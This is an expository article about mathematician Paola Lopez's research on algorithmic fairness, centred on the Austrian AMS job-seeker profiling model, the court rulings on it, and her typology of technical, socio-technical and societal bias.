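# Paola Lopez: from mathematics to algorithmic fairness and legal philosophy

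## Mathematical training, research posts and present position

Paola Lopez is a mathematician who studies what happens to people when states use statistical and AI systems to make decisions about them. She has worked at the University of Bremen since 2024 and is writing a doctoral thesis at the law faculty of the University of Vienna. In 2018 the Austrian Public Employment Service (Arbeitsmarktservice, or AMS) announced a statistical model for sorting unemployed people by their predicted chances of finding work. Lopez published the first scholarly paper on this "AMS algorithm" in 2019. She has since proposed a typology of bias in data and a theory about which people such systems are most likely to harm.

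*Data-based algorithmic systems and individuals* (2022), the exposé, or formal research plan, for Lopez's thesis, starts from two systems outside Austria that illustrate the problem. One was SyRI ("system risk indication"), which Dutch welfare authorities used to look for benefit fraud. It combined citizens' records, including those on work, fines, taxes, housing, education, debts and benefits, and picked out "unlikely citizen profiles" for further investigation. The authorities did not tell the people concerned, and in practice they used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In early 2020 a Dutch court found it incompatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

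Her other example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and the police send patrols there. Officers record more crime where they patrol, the new records go back into the software, and the forecast for the same district rises again. Critics also argue that the extra patrols fall disproportionately on poor neighbourhoods and communities of colour. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban the practice. In both cases, Lopez is interested in the position of the people subject to the system, such as welfare claimants or criminal suspects, who have little power over the state body that runs it and cannot simply go elsewhere.

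### Degree and posts

Lopez is a mathematician by training, according to the profile *Paola Lopez* from the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin institute that studies the networked society. She holds the title Mag.a, the feminine form of the Austrian *Magister*, a master's-level degree. Neither the profile nor her biography at Bremen gives the university or year of her mathematics degree, or explains what led her to algorithmic systems.

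In Vienna, Lopez held a position at the Department of Legal Philosophy under uni:docs, the university's funding programme for outstanding early-career researchers in all disciplines. She most likely started between October 2019 and 20 November 2022. The University of Vienna's *uni:docs ForscherInnen 2019* (2019) lists the 25 people who took up such posts in October 2019, and she is not among them. She had one by 20 November 2022, when the law faculty's doctoral school introduced her in a series on its uni:docs researchers, part of Ars Iuris Vienna's blog *humans of ars iuris*.

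Lopez made two short research visits to the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. She was a research fellow in its group "Quantification and Social Regulation" from 15 March to 3 July 2020, and in its group "Digitalization, Sustainability, and Participation" from 17 November 2023 to 16 January 2024. In May 2023, between the two visits, the institute's interview *Paola Lopez* (2023) placed her at Legal Philosophy in Vienna. By then she was also an associate researcher in another Berlin group, "Technology, Power and Domination", an affiliation she has kept. That year the German Informatics Society and the German research ministry chose her as one of their ten "AI Newcomers".

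Lopez, a mathematician with a law thesis, now works in the information management group at the University of Bremen. The university's staff page *Paola Lopez* lists the group under the Faculty of Mathematics and Computer Science. Her stated research interests include legal philosophy, the state's use of algorithmic systems, and fairness in AI. She also belongs to a lab at ZeMKI, Bremen's centre for media, communication and information research.

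She has also kept ties to Vienna as a research fellow at the University of Vienna's Department of Innovation and Digitalisation in Law, which welcomed her in an undated announcement, *Research Fellow*. The fellowship had begun by November 2024. The department's biography, *Mag. Paola Lopez*, also lists her as a member of a working group on AI and human rights at the Austrian Research Foundation. Since 2024 she has written a column on AI for the German magazine *Merkur*.

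In July 2026, ZeMKI listed Lopez's post as Bremen and her role at the Vienna law department as a fellowship. The Weizenbaum Institute's profile still lists her as "currently" at Legal Philosophy in Vienna, but this is out of date, because by July 2025 the University of Vienna listed her among the department's former uni:docs researchers.

### A mathematician's doctorate in law

Lopez's doctorate is in Interdisciplinary Legal Studies, a PhD programme at Vienna's law faculty. In March 2022 Lopez's supervisors were Elisabeth Holzleithner, a professor in the Department of Legal Philosophy, where legal gender studies is also a research field, and Ben Wagner, then an assistant professor at TU Delft in the Netherlands.

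Lopez came closest to explaining why she took the project to lawyers in the 2023 interview with the Weizenbaum Institute. She observed that most tests for bias are quantitative, and that engineers tend to accept their results because numbers are "the language of the technical community". For that reason she thought debates about bias were better at producing specific changes than debates about ethics. But a bias test covers one tool at a time, not the inequalities of resources and power around it, which existed before the software. This explains the shape of the thesis well enough, though she did not say whether it was also her motive for going to a law faculty.

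In the thesis, Lopez needs mathematics first to explain to readers without mathematical training how a system arrives at its output. She wants to find where somebody made a choice in the calculation and ask how that choice affects the people the system assesses. Mathematics also matters to whether a system can be fixed, since a technical correction can sometimes remove the discriminatory part but in other cases is impossible even in theory. This difference matters for protests against a particular system, because a promise to fix the bias cannot be kept if no correction is possible.

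The question for legal philosophy is whether a state acts justly when it subjects dependent people to such systems, even if the calculations are flawless. The exposé also allows for the opposite possibility, that a state might owe its citizens efficient algorithmic methods because they help it manage limited resources. The 2022 plan was to examine how far positive law, through anti-discrimination and data protection rules, provides remedies for a person who faces a harmful output.

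Lopez draws her attention to who bears the harm from intersectional feminist theory. Intersectionality is the claim that disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine in ways that cannot be understood by examining each alone. On this view, an investigator who knows how a system affects women in general and migrants in general may still know little about how it affects migrant women.

She also borrows from science and technology studies, which examines scientific and technical work as a social activity. Scholars in the field, including Annemarie Mol and Lisa Gitelman, have argued that recording something as data already interferes with it, and that "raw data" do not exist. An employment office's file on a jobseeker, for instance, has boxes only for the facts that an official chose to include. This point is awkward for mathematicians to accept because they usually start with a table of data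 and ask what follows from it. Lopez starts by asking how the table was made.

The project has grown since 2022. The exposé planned four chapters and two case studies, the AMS algorithm and one Lopez had yet to choose. According to a later description of the thesis, ZeMKI's *Data-based algorithmic systems and individuals*, it now has several case studies and covers generative AI as well as systems that classify people. The areas of government it covers are education, social welfare, asylum and criminal prosecution. Lopez has already published much of the material in the AMS study, the bias typology, and papers from 2023 and 2024 at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for research on algorithmic fairness.

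Lopez had apparently not completed the doctorate by the summer of 2026. In July, her ZeMKI biography described her as "currently finalizing" it, and in August the centre still presented the thesis as a project in progress.

### Data-based algorithmic systems

The thesis studies "data-based algorithmic systems", Lopez's own term for systems that draw conclusions about a case from data on past cases. The term covers everything from simple statistical regression to deep learning, the technique behind today's large AI models.

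Logistic regression, which Lopez names as an elementary member of the family, is a convenient place to see how such systems work. Suppose a hospital has records of past patients. For each of them it knows some features, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, such as age and blood pressure, and whether a heart attack followed. Logistic regression estimates the probability $p$ of a heart attack with the formula

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

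Each weight $b_i$ measures how strongly a feature raises or lowers the probability. A fitting procedure, rather than a doctor, sets the weights by searching for the values that best match what happened to the past patients, whose records are the training data. The hospital can then enter a new patient's features and obtain a prediction, which is a number between 0 and 1. A neural network uses many layers of calculation instead of a single sum and has vastly more weights, but it also learns them from examples.

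Lopez uses her own example of a heart attack to show that the data don't settle every choice in a prediction. "A heart attack in the near future" is too vague to calculate with, so somebody has to fix a period, say the next four weeks. If the hospital wants to reserve extra care for patients at risk, somebody also has to choose the threshold that determines who counts as at risk. With a threshold of 45 per cent, a patient at 46 per cent gets the extra care and a patient at 44 per cent does not, although their calculated risks are almost the same.

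Prediction in this sense need not concern the future. In the 2023 interview with the Weizenbaum Institute, Lopez described a tool that Twitter used to crop users' pictures for previews. It predicted which area of a picture people would look at first and cropped around that area. Its training data came from test participants whose eye movements were tracked as they looked at images. In effect, the tool applied the viewing habits of a few people to pictures from everyone on the platform. Lopez cautioned that nobody can be quite sure the tool predicted what it was supposed to, because machine learning systems remain partly opaque.

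Lopez avoids the term "artificial intelligence" for two reasons. First, its meaning has changed. When John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer project on artificial intelligence in 1955, they assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In that approach, programmers write the rules, whereas current machine learning derives them from data, and Lopez wants a term that marks this difference. Second, she wants to include traditional statistics, which many people would not consider AI. She calls her definition "epistemic", meaning that it classifies systems by the kind of knowledge they produce rather than by their technique.

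The Austrian AMS algorithm assesses a jobseeker by statistical comparison with the employment service's earlier cases. Under Lopez's definition, it belongs to the same family as a neural network, so calling it "only statistics" does not exempt it from criticism. The technique makes little difference to the jobseeker, since either kind of system bases the assessment on how other people fared.

The definition has two drawbacks. It covers both small regression models and large neural networks, although an outsider who obtains the weights can read off what each feature contributes only in the small model. That difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to contest a decision. The definition also leaves out programs that merely apply rules written by officials, such as one that calculates a benefit from a fixed formula, and those can harm dependent people too. The boundary is reasonable for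 a thesis about inference from past cases, though automated government is a wider subject.

As for "data-driven", the other common label, the exposé contains no argument against it, and Lopez uses the word there herself.

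## The Austrian job-seeker algorithm, 2018 to 2020

The AMS algorithm was a logistic regression that sorted unemployed people into group A (high chances of finding work), group B (medium) and group C (low). Its official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS). The employment service had been developing it since 2016 and wanted to make it compulsory for counsellors from January 2021, according to a 2023 judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*).

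The service planned to treat the groups differently. In a short text for communicating with clients, the AMS explained that outside providers would take over intensive one-to-one support for people with low chances. This would free its own counsellors to focus on people with medium chances and on its core business of filling vacancies. Everyone would still get help finding a job. People in group C would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, but not to expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on the later litigation.

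Lopez was a doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna's mathematics faculty when she published *Reinforcing Intersectional Inequality via the AMS Algorithm in Austria* (2019) through the STS Conference Graz, a meeting for science and technology studies. The paper divides the system into three parts: the data on past cases, the target variables, and the thresholds.

### Data, targets and thresholds

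The main public source on the design is *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), the method documentation by the model's developers at the research firm Synthesis Forschung. The developers drew on the service's records, which grow by about 1.2 million cases a year, and used cases from 2015 and 2016 so that they could look up what had happened to each person afterwards. The model used gender, age group, citizenship, education, health impairment, care duties (for women only), occupation, previous career and the state of the regional labour market.

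The main version of the model covered people with four years of unbroken social insurance records. Young people, migrants and others with gaps in their records got separate models, which Holl and colleagues describe as only "partially valid". The service recalculated a person's chances every three months for the first two years of unemployment and less often after that.

The target variable, which defines what the model predicts, had two versions. In the short-term version, a person succeeded by working at least 90 days without a subsidy within seven months. In the long-term version, the person needed 180 days within 24 months. Neither version took into account what the job paid or whether it matched the person's training. The short-term target also favoured some careers. Other things being equal, people who had registered as unemployed in at least three of the previous four years scored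 much better than people who had never done so. The documentation does not explain this, but it is probably because of seasonal workers, who lose their jobs every year and soon find new ones.

Anyone whose short-term chance exceeded 66 per cent went into group A, anyone whose long-term chance was below 25 per cent went into group C, and everyone else went into group B. Holl and colleagues considered how often the forecasts came true when they set these thresholds. Nothing about the labour market requires 25 per cent rather than 20 or 30, yet that threshold determined how many people the service would send to outside providers.

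### A worked example

For the short-term chance at the start of a case, Holl and colleagues published the whole equation. The logistic formula from the heart attack example turns the following sum, $z$, into a probability, $p$:

$$z = 0.10 - 0.14\,x_{\text{female}} - 0.70\,x_{\text{aged 50+}} - 0.67\,x_{\text{impaired}} + \dots$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if not. If every $x$ is 0, the person is an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, a service occupation, no impairment, a good regional labour market, steady past employment and no earlier spell of unemployment. His $z$ is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52 per cent.

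One example involves three job-seekers in service occupations: a man, a woman whose entries are identical to his apart from gender, and a woman with several disadvantages.

| Entry | Man | Woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gender | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Age | −0.13 (30–49) | −0.13 (30–49) | −0.70 (50+) |
| Citizenship | 0 (Austrian) | 0 (Austrian) | −0.05 (non-EU) |
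| Education | +0.28 (apprenticeship) | +0.28 (apprenticeship) | 0 (compulsory school) |
| Health impairment | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Region of type 3 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Employed under 75% of the last four years | 0 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Unemployed in one of those years | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| A spell of 180 days or longer | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| **Sum ($z$)** | **0.72** | **0.58** | **−2.53** |
| **Chance ($p$)** | **67%** | **64%** | **7%** |

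The man goes into group A. The first woman misses it by two percentage points, but would have got in if she were a man. If she also had care duties, her chance of working 90 days in the next seven months would drop to 61 per cent. The second woman's chance is 7 per cent.

She would very likely be placed in group C, but that figure does not establish it, because C depends on the long-term target and the documentation gives no coefficients for that target. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reported that the service had released only two of the 96 models it was said to use. Most job-seekers could therefore not have done this calculation for themselves.

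### Intersectionality and group C

Lopez's objection to the system concerns people like the second woman, and it draws on intersectionality, an idea from American law. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, and one of her main examples was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a 1976 case in which five Black women challenged the carmaker's practice of laying off the newest workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, so the Black women who worked there had little seniority, and all those hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It also dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another suit, which Black workers had brought against the company over race alone. The court would not let the plaintiffs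 combine the two grounds, so it did not recognize a harm that fell on Black women in particular.

Lopez applies this to the three groups. Her argument runs in four steps:

1. The labour market disadvantages some people, and the records of past cases reflect this. A model fitted to those records gives a lower score to new job-seekers who resemble them.
2. A single disadvantage may do little harm. It can leave a person in group B or move her there from A, and B is the group the service most wants to support.
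3. Several disadvantages together can push a person below the threshold for group C.
4. The service sends group C to outside agencies and concentrates its own resources on B.

People with several disadvantages therefore lose support because of the same inequalities that made them need it, which is what Lopez means by "reinforcing" in her title. An auditor who checked only how women fare on average could miss this effect, since some women gain from being moved into group B.

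The published coefficients mostly support the first step. Being a woman, being over 50 and having a health impairment all lower the score. The effect of citizenship is less clear, because non-EU citizens lose only 0.05 while citizens of other EU countries gain 0.16. The best evidence for the third step is how cases were distributed. At the start of a case, 4 per cent of people with complete insurance records fell into C. Among people in Vienna with fragmented records, such as those returning to work after a break, the share was 29 per cent, and practically none were in A. Holl and colleagues report these figures without comment, but they show how easily a patchy career could put someone in the bottom group.

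Lopez's argument requires only a weak form of intersectionality. The published equation adds up disadvantages before converting the total into a probability, and being a woman subtracts 0.14 from that total for Austrians and migrants alike. The disadvantages have a combined effect on a woman's support because together they can move her across the threshold. Crenshaw makes the stronger claim that disadvantages can do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms. The equation has no term for such an effect, so it would overestimate the chances of anyone who suffers it. It combines two personal characteristics only in the entry for care duties, which applies only to women.

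### Using the model as a diagnosis

Lopez proposed using the model to diagnose inequality rather than discarding it. If being a woman or being over 50 lowers the predicted chance of employment when everything else is equal, that is information about the labour market that a public body could act on. The service would then direct support to group C first. The regression could stay the same, because only the policy attached to its result would change.

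This proposal is attractive because it separates who has poor chances from who should get help, two questions the service had tied together. But it is harder to carry out than it sounds. The coefficient for women understates their disadvantage because other entries contain part of it. A woman who worked less in the past because she was raising children loses 0.74 for her employment record, and the model does not count this under gender. A coefficient also cannot show whether employers discriminated or something else caused the disadvantage.

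The model predicts how likely people are to find work, not how much a training course would help them. Suppose a course raised the chances of finding work from 50 to 55 per cent for people in group B and from 15 to 30 per cent for people in group C. Spending on group C would then be both fairer and more efficient. If the gains were reversed, the service would have to choose between fairness and efficiency, and Lopez's priority for group C would need a defence on grounds of justice.

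### The employment service's replies

The same gap weakens the service's own case, which rested on efficiency. The AMS expected its support to be more successful if it took people's chances into account. That is a reasonable aim on a limited budget, but the published model doesn't estimate how much support helps each group. The expectation that group B would benefit most therefore doesn't answer Lopez. The fourth step of her argument is somewhat weaker, though, because group C would have kept access to most measures, so the change she criticised was a shift of resources rather than a complete withdrawal of support.

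Its second defence was accuracy. According to the documentation, forecasts at the start of a case were right for 80 per cent of people in A and 85 per cent in C. These figures are less impressive than they look, because Holl and colleagues counted any chance above 50 per cent as a forecast of success and the rest as forecasts of failure. Everyone in C has a chance below 25 per cent, so the forecast for that group is always failure. If the probabilities are roughly right, that forecast must be correct more than 75 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, the rate in A must exceed 66 per cent. The figures show that the probabilities were sound on average, but they leave out group B, which made up most of the cases at that stage. Even with 85 per cent accuracy in C, about 2,600 of the group's roughly 17,600 cases would have succeeded despite the forecast.

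Accuracy also does not answer the main criticism. If employers avoid older applicants, a model that predicts poor chances for them will be accurate. In her later typology, Lopez calls this societal bias, where the data correctly represent an inequality.

The service's third reply was that a counsellor always had the final say and that the model supplied only a "second opinion". This has some force, because a counsellor could take into account a client's motivation, debts, addiction or housing, which the model left out. Counsellors also had to record when a client disagreed with the assessment. But Doris Allhutter, who studied the system at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, points out in her lecture slides that a number that looks objective puts counsellors in a difficult position, because they must either follow it or overrule it. And even if a counsellor corrects every mistaken score, the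 policy still sends people who really do have poor chances to the outside agencies.

AlgorithmWatch reported that Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, did not deny that the algorithm was discriminatory, but replied that the service had committed half of its resources to supporting women and that women were underrepresented in group C. The documentation breaks down only one population by gender, people with complete records at the start of a case, and women in that population were overrepresented in group C. Among them, 5 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men fell into C, while 21 per cent of women and 39 per cent of men were in A. Kopf may have been counting all unemployed people, including the long-term unemployed, in which case his claim could still be true.

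The spending commitment addresses the charge that the system would shortchange women as a whole, but not Lopez's objection. The service could spend half its budget on women and nearly all of that half on women in group B, which would do nothing for an older migrant woman with a health impairment. General Motors was in the same position when it could point to the white women it employed.

### The public debate

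Lopez also argued the case outside academic publications. In October 2019 she wrote an article for the Austrian technology site Futurezone with Florian Cech, Fabian Fischer, Soheil Human and Ben Wagner, who later became her supervisor. Its title, "Dem AMS-Algorithmus fehlt der Beipackzettel", means "The AMS algorithm lacks a package leaflet", the sheet that lists a medicine's uses and side effects. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, reported her analysis of the thresholds in English the same year. An AMS representative told the organisation that the algorithm complied with all anti-discrimination rules.

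The government was defending the project at the time. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the social ministry (BMASGK) promised that a recognised research institute would observe the introduction and report regularly, so that problems could be fixed quickly. Researchers at the Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) studied the system and were critical of it. The summary on the ÖAW's *AMS algorithm* page describes far-reaching consequences for job-seekers and staff, and recommends that people affected by such systems have a right to see their data and to object.

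### The court case

Lopez had already identified the legal question that would occupy the courts for five years. In her slides, Allhutter credits Lopez's 2019 paper with the point that a semi-automated system falls outside both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Austria's Equal Treatment Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that significantly affect them. As long as a counsellor formally makes the decision, a public body can argue that the article does not apply.

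The pandemic first delayed the system. In April, the AMS (2020) told the digital rights group epicenter.works that the system would not start on 1 July as planned. Then, on 16 August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned it from January 2021, unless the service had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority argued that the AMS law described the service's tasks in general terms but did not authorise profiling, which produces new information about a person. It also thought Article 22 applied, because the counsellors' final say rested on internal guidelines that nobody outside the AMS could enforce, and in some cases a counsellor might simply adopt the score.

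The AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It held that existing law allowed the service to process the data and that decisions made by counsellors were not fully automated. The authority had warned that counsellors with little time would adopt the scores routinely, but the court considered this risk irrelevant to whether the processing itself was lawful.

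On 21 December 2023, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision. It agreed that the service had a legal basis for processing the data. But two weeks earlier, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the European Court of Justice had ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if another party's later decision depends heavily on it. The Austrian judges applied this to the AMS and held that calculating the score would be an automated decision if the score largely determined a person's group, even if a counsellor had the final say. The lower court had not established how counsellors were supposed to use the score, so it had to hear the case again.

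On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS a second time. According to PPC Land, the judges found that counsellors always spoke to the client first, could ask for an explanation of the score, and were authorised or even obliged to depart from it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and managers could step in if a counsellor routinely accepted its suggestions. The court therefore considered the human involvement "substantive".

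Lopez's warning about the legal gap holds up only in part. Since 2023 an Austrian authority can no longer avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign off on the result, but the 2025 judgment shows that it can still avoid it through training and internal controls. The judges relied heavily on these because the system had never gone beyond a voluntary pilot, so they had little evidence of how counsellors would behave once its use was compulsory. The dispute was over data protection throughout, and no court decided whether the model discriminated or whether sending group C to outside agencies was unjust to people who depend on the state for help.

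The court victory came too late to save the system. The ban had also covered storing the data, so the AMS deleted everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, Kopf explained in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. He said almost all of the 2.5-million-euro investment was lost and ruled out a revival, adding that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in a European Union database, describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use", although the tool no longer existed. The data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal. Whether or not it did, the algorithm appears to have remained out of use in 2026.

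## Kinds of bias and the limits of testing for it, 2021 to 2023

A system such as the AMS algorithm can disadvantage women whether its data are accurate or not. Lopez built a typology on the difference between these two cases in *Bias does not equal bias* (2021), an article in *Internet Policy Review*. She wanted a way to tell whether a given biased system could be fixed, at least in theory.

### Two questions about the data

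Lopez first asks whether the data deviate systematically from what they should represent. If they do, she asks whether structural inequality causes the deviation. Her simplest example of a deviation with another cause is a thermometer next to a heater, which always reads too high.

| Type of bias | Do the data deviate? | Structural inequality | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely technical | Yes | Does not cause the deviation | Pre-pandemic job data used in the pandemic | Better data, target or model |
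| Socio-technical | Yes | Causes the deviation | Health costs used to measure medical need | Better data, target or model |
| Societal | No | Appears correctly in the data | Lower scores for women in the AMS algorithm | A different use of the system |

The best-known earlier typology, published by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum in 1996, sorts biases by where they come from. "Pre-existing" bias comes from society, as when developers make educational software that appeals more to boys. "Technical" bias comes from the constraints of the technology, as when a database that matches organ donors with patients gives people on the first screen an advantage over people on later ones. "Emergent" bias appears in use, as when a medical program for AIDS patients has no way to take in new discoveries.

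Lopez's categories divide bias differently. Friedman and Nissenbaum would presumably call both the health costs and the AMS scores pre-existing bias, since both come from society. Lopez separates them because better data could help only with the health costs.

### Why she turned to anti-discrimination law

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it treats people unfairly, on "unreasonable or inappropriate" grounds. Lopez objects that they never define those words precisely. Computer scientists have since proposed many definitions of fairness, but anyone who uses one has to justify the choice. Lopez therefore takes her standard from anti-discrimination law, where legislators have already named the inequalities they consider unacceptable. Austrian law protects people from employment discrimination based on gender but not on education, so a lower AMS score for women counts as undesirable,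 while a lower score for people with little schooling does not.

This gives an investigator a definite answer, but it also brings in the law's gaps. Lopez concedes that the law mostly considers one ground of discrimination at a time, which was Crenshaw's complaint about the General Motors case, and that neither the EU directives nor the main US statutes treat poverty as a protected feature.

The second gap is a serious weakness in a tool for studying welfare systems. If a welfare database records poor claimants' mistakes more thoroughly than other people's, under the typology this is purely technical bias, like the misplaced thermometer, unless the difference also follows a protected feature such as ethnicity.

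### When the data are wrong

Lopez's main example of technical bias is the AMS model during the COVID-19 pandemic. Logistic regression has no variable for time, so its forecasts rely on the labour market treating people as it did before. That assumption failed when employment swung sharply in tourism, retail and construction, where many workers have insecure jobs, and Lopez judged the forecasts useless.

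The service could have refitted the model to newer cases, but the model would always have been out of date because the long-term target takes 24 months to observe. Nobody could have known the outcome of a case from April 2020 until April 2022. Lopez says that every predictive system based on data is biased towards the past, a bias that new data can reduce but not remove.

She illustrates socio-technical bias with the work of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found in 2018 that several widely used gender classification programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Two standard sets of test photographs contained so few People of Colour that a program could misclassify them and still score well overall.

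Her medical example is a US program that helps decide which patients get extra care. Its developers wanted to predict medical need but used health costs as an easier-to-measure proxy. The health system spends less on Black patients, so a Black patient with the same score as a white patient was typically much sicker. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered this in 2019, estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

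Lopez says that outsiders can apply her typology without opening the "black box", because they can see discrepancies in the results. The health case suggests that these discrepancies are not enough. If a program gives one group lower risk scores, that group may be healthier or the program may be underestimating its illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues could tell which was true only by comparing the scores with evidence of patients' health.

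Earlier in 2021, Lopez had written about medical prediction in the *Merkur* article *Artificial Intelligence und die normative Kraft des Faktischen* ("Artificial intelligence and the normative force of the factual"). She argued that health is too complex to measure uniformly, even with complete patient data. If she is right, a better proxy than cost would make the program fairer, but the program still wouldn't measure health itself.

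### When the data are right

Societal bias is the type that matters most to her criticism of the AMS. She accepts the lower score for women as a correct, if simplified, picture of how the labour market treats them.

Her other case is the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a questionnaire for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its items include unemployment, money problems, suspension from school and an arrest before the age of 16. To Lopez, this list shows how closely racialised poverty overlaps with the kinds of crime that the state punishes. The tool records the effects of an unequal society, but its users take them as neutral facts about one person, who then gets stricter treatment.

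The LS/CMI does not fit neatly into one type of bias, however. Lopez classes the over-policing of some neighbourhoods as socio-technical bias, because extra patrols produce extra records. This distorts the answers to the question about early arrests, but the answers to the question about unemployment may be accurate.

She concedes that the boundary is blurred and gives an example from the AMS, whose database allowed only "male" and "female" although Austrian law recognises further options. One can say that the gender entry misrepresents some people, or that it correctly depicts a society that sorts everyone into two genders. To choose, an investigator must first decide which reality the data should match.

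Another recidivism tool, COMPAS, raises a mathematical difficulty. Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica showed in 2016 that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Lopez counts this as socio-technical bias, but unequal error rates do not prove that the data are wrong. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends. Precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and recall is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags, is then

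$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\cdot\text{recall}$$

A tool can have 60 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall in each of two groups but wrongly flag their non-reoffenders at different rates. The rate is 40 per cent in a group where half the people reoffend and 17 per cent in a group where 30 per cent do. This gap appears even if every record is correct, so an auditor needs separate evidence about the data before deciding which type of bias is present.

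### What repair can and cannot do

Lopez concludes that technical and socio-technical bias can in theory be repaired, while societal bias requires a change in how people use the system. She doesn't think repair is always desirable. Google advertised better face recognition on its Pixel 4 phone with a video of a Black woman unlocking it in the dark. The company and its contractors were then accused of targeting homeless Black people to collect faces for training.

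Attempts to remove bias can also fail in practice. According to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, Amsterdam revised a model for detecting welfare fraud after tests revealed bias. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a real-world pilot, and the city scrapped the system.

Lopez also makes a mathematical argument about societal bias. The AMS model works by distinguishing between groups, so she thinks removing gender, age and the other sensitive variables, or balancing the data, would make it collapse. Elsewhere in the article she says only that removing gender would lower its accuracy, a much weaker and more plausible claim. Without gender, the regression would still have education, occupation, region and employment history. In the worked example, gender made a difference of only three percentage points.

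Other entries already reflect part of the gender difference, so the model would still work after the repair, and much of the inequality would remain. This supports Lopez's practical conclusion better than if the model stopped working.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, tested what fairness methods could do for the AMS model. They had data on 678 job-seekers under 25 in Vienna and used 30 per cent of them for evaluation. They applied the service's published weights for young adults and also trained a new logistic regression. Then they tried several corrections for gender:

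| Model | Accuracy | Gap in share placed in group A | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS model | 67% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AMS model, predictions adjusted afterwards | 64% | 2 points | 4 points |
| New regression | 69% | 30 points | 23 points |
| New regression, training data reweighted | 66% | 10 points | 9 points |
| New regression, fairness constraint in training | 66% | 12 points | 0 points |

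A positive gap means a higher figure for women. A false positive is someone the model placed in group A who did not find work. Placement in A meant less support, so the model wrongly withheld help from women more often than from men. A high score could therefore harm women too, which is easy to miss when looking only at the negative weight for women in the main model.

The corrections reduced the gaps and lowered accuracy by about three points, so balancing the results did not make accuracy collapse. But the evidence is thin. The published rates imply that, of the roughly 200 people in the evaluation, the AMS model placed only about 20 in A and about a third found work. Predicting that no one would find work would therefore have been right about as often as the model was.

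The young people in the study could not be assigned to group C, because the service did not allow outside support for that age group. The study therefore does not address Lopez's main objection.

The methods also do not settle what equality requires. Demographic parity requires each group to get a given result equally often, so it would put equal shares of men and women in A. If women have poorer chances, equal shares would hide their greater need for support. Equal error rates avoid that problem, but someone must still decide who gets help. Research on German job-seekers supports Lopez's emphasis on this decision. Christoph Kern and colleagues found in 2024 that different rules for classifying people could have very different consequences for fairness, according to a summary by the Munich Center for Machine Learning.

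### Three tests of Twitter's cropping tool

By 2023 Lopez had turned from biased data to tests for bias. Her FAccT paper *Power and Resistance in the Twitter Bias Discourse* (2023) studies Twitter's image-cropping tool, and ZeMKI describes it as a study of the pitfalls of quantitative bias testing. The paper takes up one page in the conference proceedings. The full text is a chapter in *Algorithmic Regimes* (2024), edited by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues.

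The eye-tracking data behind the tool came from few people. One set came from 120 viewers, with 24 looking at each picture, and another from only 15. The tool scored each point of a new picture by how likely it was to draw the eye, and usually cropped around the highest-scoring point. If two faces had almost equal scores, the preview could show one and leave out the other.

In September 2020 users complained that the previews cut out Black people. One posted a strip with photographs of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell whichever order they were in. On 1 October, Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its own tests had found no racial or gender bias. It had made only 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, so few that chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either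 way, and the test could easily miss a moderate preference.

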